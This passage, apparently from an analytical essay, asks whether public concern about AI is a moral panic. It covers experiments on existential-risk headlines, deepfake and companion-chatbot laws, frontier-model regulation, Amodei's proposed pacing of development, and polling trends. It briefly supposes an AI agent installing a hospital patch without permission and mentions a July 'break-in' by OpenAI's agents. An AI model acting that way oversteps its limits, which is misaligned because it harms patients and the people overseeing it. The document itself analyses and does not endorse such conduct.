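Like Luccioni and LaCroix, *Nature* has objected that existential warnings draw attention away from present harms. Its 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, separates observable risks, such as job losses and the concentration of power, from speculative ones, and argues that talk of speculative risks uses up policymakers' attention and money. But a speculative risk can become observable within months. The surge in AI-assisted hacking that was forecast in June 2026 had been observed by November.

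Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

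The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes they produced:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
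| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the objection, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their results for the number of tests because three or four would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold, and of the six changes only the rise of 0.18 clearly passed it.

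This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the few minutes afterwards. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, while a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose among them, as does a newspaper deciding what to put on its front page. Hoes worded the finding carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

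### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, rejects an assumption shared by both sides of the argument about distraction, that immediate and existential risks are separate. The usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many less severe disruptions slowly wear down a society's resilience until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions are the familiar social risks of AI, including misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and economic instability. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

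Modest damage to several systems at once could greatly raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a country can get through a war or a flood unless three or more of its electricity, payments, communications, hospitals and government offices are down at the same time. If each of these five systems has a 1 per cent chance of being down on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are down is about 1 in 100,000. If cyberattacks and botched patches raise each system's chance to 10 per cent, that figure rises to about 1 in 117, which is nearly 900 times as likely. Real systems also depend on one another, as hospitals do on electricity, which makes joint failures more likely still.

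The step from there to an existential catastrophe is much harder. A country that loses its payments and hospitals for a month has suffered a disaster, but other countries can help it rebuild, and the hypothesis requires a collapse that nobody can reverse. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies. Disruption could also leave organisations stronger if they replace their old, insecure systems after an attack. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, likens the coming years of hacking and patching to a forest fire that clears away the brush, according to Johnson's article.

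Someone who treats every faked video as a step towards the end of civilisation is also telling a story like "It's Not Only This", the story of general decline that Cohen found in the reaction to the Mods and Rockers. Kasirzadeh's version is better because it depends on causal links that researchers could examine, such as whether false reports slow the repair of a power grid.

### Nearness or a culprit?

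In these cases, a visible culprit predicted hostility better than the timing of the harm did, and a visible victim probably made it stronger. Hostility was strongest over cheating, where teachers had students to accuse, and over companions, where there were bereaved parents and named companies. Deepfakes were just as immediate, but blame was spread so widely that hostility stayed weak. The outages produced no folk devil, even though people were already stuck at airports and locked out of their email. People who fear catastrophe can name culprits but can't point to children who have died, which may be why campaigners and lawyers express most of the anger.

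The comparison is partly circular, because a panic can create the culprit who seems to explain it. The Mods became a recognisable enemy only after newspapers had described them as one. But the scare about AI companions had a culprit from the start, because the mother's lawsuit named the company. After the outages, people looked for a culprit but couldn't agree on one. This suggests that having a culprit helps cause a panic and isn't only a result of it, though a few cases chosen for their prominence can't prove that.

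Timing affects how quickly a scare ends. The deepfake alarm had a deadline, and attention fell when it passed, whereas concern about cheating and AI companions has no deadline and has lasted for years. Timing also affects which alarms people later call panics, because they can check short-range predictions sooner. Most known false alarms will therefore be near-term scares, even if long-term fears are exaggerated just as often.

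Suppose the next hospital outage kills a patient, and investigators trace it to a patch that one company's AI agent installed without permission. The company would probably face hostility within days, although the patch might be no more dangerous than those of November 2026.

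## Are governments answering AI concern with precaution or with crackdowns?

After Clacton, the police, the courts and politicians did far more than punish the people who had broken windows. Cohen found three tendencies in this control culture: diffusion, as measures spread outwards from the place where the trouble began; escalation, as they became harsher; and innovation, as officials took or demanded new powers.

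### How a control culture acts

The local police first called on neighbouring forces. Scotland Yard and the Home Office then became involved, the Royal Air Force flew police to the resorts, and motoring organisations' patrols warned of scooters heading for the coast. People who believed that the youths were rich and vicious thought ordinary fines would have no effect on them, so they called for their scooters to be confiscated or for forced labour. Cohen collected 140 public statements about the trouble at Margate in which people proposed a specific remedy. In 28 per cent of these, they asked for more police powers or equipment, such as road blocks, tear gas and dogs, and in 14 per cent they asked for corporal punishment. They asked for less publicity in only 7 per cent.

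The measures also reached people who had nothing to do with the fighting, an effect Cohen called "widening the net". A few weeks before Clacton, Brighton's chief constable had said that the beatniks who slept on the beach were no nuisance. Councillors later suggested hosing them off the beach or waking them at five in the morning with searchlights.

The law often changes after a panic, but the panic may only speed up a change already under way. Parliament was already passing a drugs bill when the Mods and Rockers appeared, and Critcher notes that Parliament strengthened the bill in response. Cohen thought that this bill and the new criminal damage measure were as much rituals as remedies.

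Precautionary regulation acts earlier than a crackdown and applies to producers. It gives them duties before anyone has proved that their product does harm. These may include assessing its risks, testing it, reporting accidents or delaying its release. Four questions help to distinguish the two approaches.

| Test | Typical crackdown | Typical precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Offenders, users or one notorious product | Everyone who makes a certain kind of product |
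| What triggers it? | A scandal or a crime | A feature of the product, such as its size |
| What evidence does it need? | A victim or an outcry | A plausible route to serious harm |
| Can officials revise it? | With difficulty, because repeal looks soft | Yes, as knowledge improves |

An ordinary burglary law also binds offenders and requires a victim, but nobody would call it a panic measure. Measures in the left-hand column suggest a control culture only when they are also spreading, becoming harsher or being applied to bystanders.

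### Sexual deepfakes and blocked chatbots

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used software to make nude pictures of several classmates and posted them online. One of the girls, fourteen-year-old Elliston Berry, campaigned with her mother for a federal law. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Anyone who publishes a sexual image of an adult without consent, real or made by AI, now faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint. Civil liberties groups fear that people will use complaints to get lawful material taken down, which would be a form of net-widening.

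England and Wales extended the law on sexual deepfakes in stages, from sharing them to creating them. Sharing one without consent became an offence in January 2024. Parliament made creating one an offence in June 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force straight away. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began getting it to undress women and children in photographs. Ministers brought the offence into force within weeks and promised to outlaw the tools too. As with the drugs bill of the 1960s, the scandal sped up a law that already existed.

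Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day. These blocks applied to one product, followed a scandal and spread quickly from country to country, so they look like crackdowns on three of the four tests. They differ on the fourth because they were easy to revise. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised safeguards. Italy's privacy regulator had done much the same with ChatGPT in 2023, stopping the service at the end of March and letting it return four weeks later with an age check and clearer information about personal data. A sudden block can therefore help regulators bargain for changes, and these blocks ended far sooner than most laws do.

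There was also much better evidence for acting on deepfakes than there had been at Clacton. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the victims were real, and a court can usually establish whether someone made or shared an image.

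### Companion chatbots

American legislators have tried both approaches to AI companions. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would forbid companies to offer AI companions to anyone under 18 and make it a crime to design a chatbot that encourages minors to kill themselves or engages them in sexual conversation. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have kept companions from children unless the company could show that its companions were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

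Newsom signed a different bill, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to software if they might otherwise think it is a person, follow a published procedure when someone mentions suicide, and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law came out of the same scare as the proposed bans, but it is mostly precautionary because it regulates producers, applies whether or not a particular chatbot has hurt anyone, and leaves the product on sale.

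The effect of a ban depends on the accuracy of the age check. Suppose a companion service has 9 million adult users and 1 million minors, and software that guesses a person's age is wrong one time in ten. The ban would shut out 900,000 minors and let 100,000 stay, but it would also shut out 900,000 adults until they proved their age, probably by handing over identity documents. The effect also depends on how the ban defines a companion. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, so a ban aimed only at products sold as artificial friends might not have covered his case. A very broad definition could include a friendly tutoring chatbot.

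Luccioni and LaCroix argue that policy meant to govern AI as a whole is bound to fail because the term is so loosely defined. Legal texts define AI as systems that infer outputs from inputs, as software that uses statistical methods for mental tasks, or as tools for automated decisions. This is a good objection to a law about "AI" in general, but it has less force against laws that name a particular kind of picture or size of model.

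### Duties on the makers of the largest models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, even if nobody has shown that the model has hurt anyone. The company must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

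California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and keeps its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of a larger developer's annual revenue. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing and follow their published plans, and it does not let California stop a dangerous model.

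The Commission can change the European threshold, and a Californian agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. Both will probably need revising, because computation is only a rough guide to danger. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a model below the threshold in 2028 may be more capable than one above it today.

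Precaution has also been losing ground in Europe. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the first of these rules until December 2027. In the same deal, they agreed to ban AI tools that undress people in photographs, starting in December 2026.

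In the United States, Congress could override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would do so for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, wants any federal law to replace state laws because it considers a patchwork of rules costly and confusing. Londono (2026) explains this position in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell.

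By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Few had got far. On 30 November, Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled, though he thought this could change when Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January.

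### The argument over slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research.

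The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but did not say when it should be used. The press made the letter sound more drastic. A CNN story published by ABC13 Houston, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said that staff had urged the government to slow development. Some of them did want that, but a person could consistently sign the letter and believe that no slowdown was needed yet.

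In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. His five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of development.

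*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes rules that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Most product regulation begins later, when something goes on sale, but starting earlier makes sense if the danger is a system that escapes from the laboratory. The government could also block training or releases, and nobody could use a new model to help develop the next one for the first 60 to 90 days.

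Anthropic has set itself a much shorter wait of 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the period might grow, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor at once. To see how much difference the length makes, suppose the next model needs 180 days of research at the old speed. Research continues at that speed during the wait, then goes twice as fast once researchers may use the newest model.

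| Waiting period | Days to the next model | Days for six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 540 |
| 14 days | 97 | 582 |
| 60 days | 120 | 720 |
| 90 days | 135 | 810 |

On these assumptions, the 14-day wait lengthens each round by less than 8 per cent, and the 90-day wait lengthens it by half. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and took the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revised the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver needed to stop. The table gives a similar speed for the 14-day wait, about 83 km/h, because the same journey would take 8 per cent longer. The 90-day wait would reduce the speed to 60 km/h.

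Anthropic has made other changes that slow it down more, at least for now. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. These changes are voluntary, and the company can reverse them.

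Other companies made similar appeals on the same day as Amodei. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability.

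### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these costs would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that other businesses use. People on the left share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

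Sacks's point about fixed costs is economically sound. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. But a legislature can exempt the smaller company, as California did with its $500 million threshold. This exemption has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

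The charge also fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory audits could keep newcomers out. A waiting period would apply to companies whose newest model is good enough to speed up research on the next, so it would heavily burden Anthropic and its closest rivals but hardly affect a start-up. Someone designing rules purely to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to choose it, though it might appeal to a leading company that wanted to stop its rivals from catching up.

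Anthropic's 14 days could reflect either good or bad faith, even though Amodei recommends at least 60 for everyone. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared losing its place would behave the same way as a cynical one that expected Congress to do nothing. The details of a bill, such as who pays and who is exempt, are better evidence of capture than the motives of the people who propose it.

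### Moratoria on data centres

Local halts to data centre construction are the strictest measures any government has taken against the AI industry's growth. Luccioni and LaCroix add Hamilton, Ontario, to the cases of San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. They attribute the halts to protests, permit difficulties, and pressure on land and electricity grids.

A moratorium resembles precaution because it is temporary and binds producers before they build. But precaution deals with uncertain harms, whereas an engineer can calculate how much power and water a proposed building will need. Most of these moratoriums are closer to ordinary planning control, like the rules a town might apply to a quarry. They can protect a local grid, but they do little about advanced AI if the company puts the same computers in the next state. They would slow the development of larger models only if many places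 refused at the same time.

Some opponents treat data centres and other AI buildings as symbols of the technology. Activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals painted "Burn the data centers" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Anger at AI can attach to a building, as anger at the Mods once attached to their scooters and anoraks. But a resident who opposes a data centre because of higher electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence.

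### When a crackdown is good policy

Calling a child-safety law a crackdown describes how officials acted and leaves open whether they were right. American campaigners exaggerated the number of missing children in the 1980s, but the panic helped to bring about laws that set up a national system for recording missing persons and a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Police need such records even if strangers abduct very few children. The centre has also proved useful for a problem nobody had in mind in 1984, because it now runs the tip line to which American internet companies must report images of child sexual abuse, including those made with AI.

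The same could be true of a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Supporters can point out that children are poor judges of a product designed to keep them talking, that parents cannot read every conversation, and that society already keeps alcohol and gambling from minors without requiring evidence that each seller has harmed someone. Opponents can reply that some lonely teenagers may find the chatbots helpful, and that others will move to services with fewer safeguards. Research could settle much of this. The father who thinks a girl should not learn about love from a product would want the ban whatever the research found. A legislature may act on that view, but it should then defend the law on moral grounds instead of citing harms it has not shown.

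Haste is still a reason to check a law, because legislators in a hurry are more likely to define an offence too broadly or overlook the adults who will have to show identification. A review after two or three years would help, and few people could call the review soft on offenders if it was in the bill from the start.

### What the mixture suggests

Governments have mostly used criminal law and sudden blocks against fake sexual images, and required paperwork and testing to guard against catastrophe. This fits the division between moral objections to AI and fear of physical harm, but it is weaker evidence for that division than it seems, because the type of harm limits the type of law. A prosecutor can charge a boy who shared a fake picture, but laws against extinction have to work before the harm occurs. Officials would therefore write different laws for the two problems even if they felt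 the same about both.

Moral outrage seems to move legislators faster than uncertainty about a hazard does. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the scandal, and almost the whole House of Representatives voted for the Take It Down Act. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than four years passed before the duties on the largest models applied. Part of that difference is technical, since a sexual image is easier to define than a systemic risk. But negotiators dealt with both kinds of measure at once in the May 2026 deal, and they postponed costly duties on producers while adding a ban that hardly anyone would oppose.

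AI companions are the most informative case because the same scare could lead to either precautionary law or a crackdown. California chose duties over a ban, so even strong feeling about children's deaths did not automatically lead to a crackdown. With advanced AI, the signs of a control culture would be prison terms for researchers, raids on hobbyists who keep copies of old models, or restrictions on harmless software that shares the name. Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block training is severe, but it targets the few companies that could build the dangerous system.

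## What measurements would tell a passing panic from a lasting concern?

In 1972, the year Cohen published his study of the Mods and Rockers, the American economist Anthony Downs asked why the public loses interest in problems that nobody has solved. His article "Up and Down with Ecology" used pollution as its example. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

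1. A problem exists and may be severe, but few people apart from experts pay attention to it.
2. The public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters a long limbo, in which attention occasionally returns.

Simonpoli (2023) attributes the decline in the fourth stage to some people becoming discouraged, others seeing that change would threaten their own position, and others getting bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage and is competing for attention. All of this can happen while the original problem gets worse.

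Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it soon stopped being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well but the third poorly, because companies release new models every few weeks and each release makes news.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looks for the pattern in government. It counts 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the United States created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's view that a problem keeps some of the attention it gains. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, is an exception.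 It had 16 changes in the 1930s and averaged about 16 per decade after the peak.

### Six indicators

A count by decade is too coarse to detect a scare that lasts a month. The table below lists six indicators drawn from Downs's cycle and research on panics. The combination is new, though most of the indicators come from earlier work. The rate of decay measures what Goode and Ben-Yehuda called volatility, and the range of claimants is a version of their criterion of consensus. The floor comes from Downs's last stage, and the spread of blame comes from Ungar. Garland wrote about the institutions that remain, as did Peters and Hogwood.

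| Indicator | How to measure it | Passing panic | Lasting concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Share of news articles on the subject in each week after a peak | Halves within weeks | Falls slowly |
| Floor | Average share in the quiet months between peaks | Returns to its old level | Is higher after each peak |
| Claimants | Jobs, parties and countries of the people who give the warning | A few similar groups | Groups with different interests |
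| Evidence | Dates of new findings, listed before looking at the coverage | Attention ignores findings | Attention rises and falls with findings |
| Blame | Share of articles that blame each party | One culprit | Many culprits |
| Institutions | Laws, agencies and budgets still active five years later | Few, or only symbolic | Several, doing regular work |

A researcher can measure how widely blame is spread with a formula that political scientists use to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament. The researcher squares each culprit's share of the blame, adds the squares, and divides 1 by the total. If 90 per cent of articles blame one group and 10 per cent blame another, the effective number of culprits is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. If the articles blame five groups equally, the number is 5.

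Evidence is the hardest indicator to measure fairly because an alarm can produce its own evidence, as with the marijuana arrests Young described. Similarly, California's requirement to report AI incidents will probably increase the number of reports even if the number of incidents stays the same. Researchers should therefore rely on findings that do not depend on how hard people are looking.

### Two invented series

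The usual formula for exponential decay, which physicists use for radioactive material, also gives a simple model of how attention fades:

A(t) = B + (P − B)e^(−kt)

Here A(t) is the amount of attention t weeks after the peak, such as the number of articles published that week. P is the amount at the peak, B is the floor at which attention eventually settles, k is the rate of decay per week, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The half-life is the time the excess over the floor takes to halve. It equals ln 2/k weeks, where ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) is about 0.693. Total attention takes longer to halve unless the floor is zero.

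Suppose newspapers publish 500 articles in the peak week of a scare about talking toys. The floor is 20 articles a week, and k is 0.173, which gives a half-life of four weeks. A scare about hospital software begins with the same figures, but further accidents revive it in each of the next two years.

| Weeks after the peak | Talking toys, and first hospital surge | Second hospital surge | Third hospital surge |
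|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 260 | 300 | 340 |
| 8 | 140 | 200 | 260 |
| 12 | 80 | 150 | 220 |
| 16 | 50 | 125 | 200 |
| Floor | 20 | 100 | 180 |

After the first surge, nobody could use the amount of coverage to tell the two scares apart. Coverage has a half-life of four weeks in every surge, so someone who measured only decay would conclude that the country had panicked about hospital software three times. But the floor between surges has risen from 20 to 180, so reporters now write about the subject in ordinary weeks too.

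A researcher can estimate the floor before attention settles. In the third surge, coverage fell by 160 articles in the first four weeks, from 500 to 340, and by 80 in the next four, to 260. If each four-week fall is half the one before, the remaining falls will add up to 80, so coverage will settle at 260 − 80 = 180. Someone who assumed that the floor was zero would calculate from the first fall that the half-life was about seven weeks instead of four.

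In real coverage, a lawsuit or another accident can interrupt the decline, and the formula then has to start again from the new peak. What counts as a fast decline also changes over time. David and colleagues report the sociologist Chris Jenks's view that bursts of moral indignation have become shorter, because an individualistic public soon loses interest in what does not affect it personally. If he is right, comparing a scare in 2026 with the Mods and Rockers would be misleading, and other news stories from 2026 would be a better comparison.

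### How many Americans are worried about AI

Polls about AI measure several things that people often confuse. The level of concern is how many people are worried now, and the trend is how that number has changed. Importance is how much AI matters to voters compared with other political issues.

Americans' concern about AI is high. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared random-sample surveys by five pollsters. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

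Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans in September 2026 were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Because the question asked whether future AI "could potentially" threaten survival, the result is good evidence that most people take the possibility seriously, but not that they expect it to happen.

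*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adates from 24 to 28 September, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) linked another poll that month to warnings from industry figures. Both polls came within weeks of Amodei's call for companies to slow down. The September results may therefore be a peak, which pollsters could check by asking the same questions again in a quieter month.

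### Whether the worry is growing

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same way over several years. Surveys that do this are rare for AI, according to Our World in Data (2026). The most useful one comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

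| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then stayed at about that level. The later changes are too small to distinguish from chance, since Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest survey alone. The comparison with 2021 is less exact because, as Roser notes, Pew then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition.

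Suppose the rise from 38 to 52 per cent in 2023 had been a passing panic, with a floor of 38 per cent and a half-life of a year, which is very slow for a panic. By the formula, the share would have fallen to 45 per cent in 2024, about 42 per cent in 2025 and about 40 per cent in 2026. It was actually 52 per cent in 2026, so on this measure the floor rose and has not come down.

But a poll of this kind measures an attitude, and people can keep an attitude without thinking about it much. The poll is also run only once a year. A scare with a half-life of four weeks would go through 13 half-lives between polls, leaving less than a five-thousandth of the original excess, so the polls could miss it entirely.

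A researcher could fill the gap by measuring, each week, the proportion of articles in a fixed set of newspapers that mention AI together with a particular danger, such as cheating, hacking or extinction. Unlike Furedi's raw count of the phrase "at risk", a proportion would not rise just because the database had grown. Searching for "AI" alone would be of little use in 2026, because so many articles about products and share prices mention it.

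Joining polls from different companies into a longer trend can create a false impression of a passing panic, because the polls differ in how many respondents are counted as unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the figure for February as 63 per cent. YouGov (2026) got 71 per cent for a similar question in May, and AP-NORC got 64 per cent in September. Together these figures look like a scare that came in the spring and had passed by the autumn. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds offered. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent, which removes the apparent rise between February and May.

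Other polling series show different trends. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before becoming less favourable in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in the same survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The mood may be improving outside the United States. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, although anxiety also rose.

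### Whether it matters to voters

Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, and their answers are the standard measure of importance. Peters and Hogwood used answers from 79 of these polls. In seven of the twelve policy areas they could compare, government reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. A weakness of the question is that war and the economy can crowd out other subjects people care about.

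*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The question was easier to answer because respondents did not have to choose between this and cheaper housing, and most also gave high importance to economic growth and the environment. Someone could want AI under human control and still vote entirely on the price of food.

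Even voters who care a great deal about AI may find it hard to vote on that concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Data centres were prominent in major races before the November elections, but votes on them may not reflect views on how fast AI should develop.

### Claimants, evidence, blame and institutions

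Concern about AI is spreading across age groups but becoming more partisan. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports rising concern among the young, whom one might have expected to like the technology most. In 2025, Pew found almost no difference between the parties. By June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Three months later, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.

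Liberals and conservatives have also diverged in their concern about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov recruits its panel from people who sign up, and Roser distrusts this method enough to exclude such polls from his comparison. Any error this causes should matter less for a trend if the same kinds of people keep signing up.

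A split along party lines would count against a moral panic in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense, because their definition requires broad agreement, but it would not mean that the concern was about to fade. Garland argues that panics with such broad agreement have become rarer, since the accused now have defenders and the media are more varied. A panic may instead become a culture war, a contest between large groups over whose way of life is better, which can last for decades.

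The evidence indicator gives a mixed result. Between 2023 and June 2026, AI went from chatbots that wrote essays to agents that could do hours of skilled work, yet the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited hardly changed. People may have already expected this progress in 2023, or they may not have been following the evidence. Worried people may also have become more worried, which Pew's question cannot detect. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid rise in concern. This came after both the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and the warnings from company leaders, which were too close together for a poll to separate their effects.

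Americans' distrust over AI is spread across several institutions, as Ungar would expect, although distrust is weaker than blame. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and Semafor reports that only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

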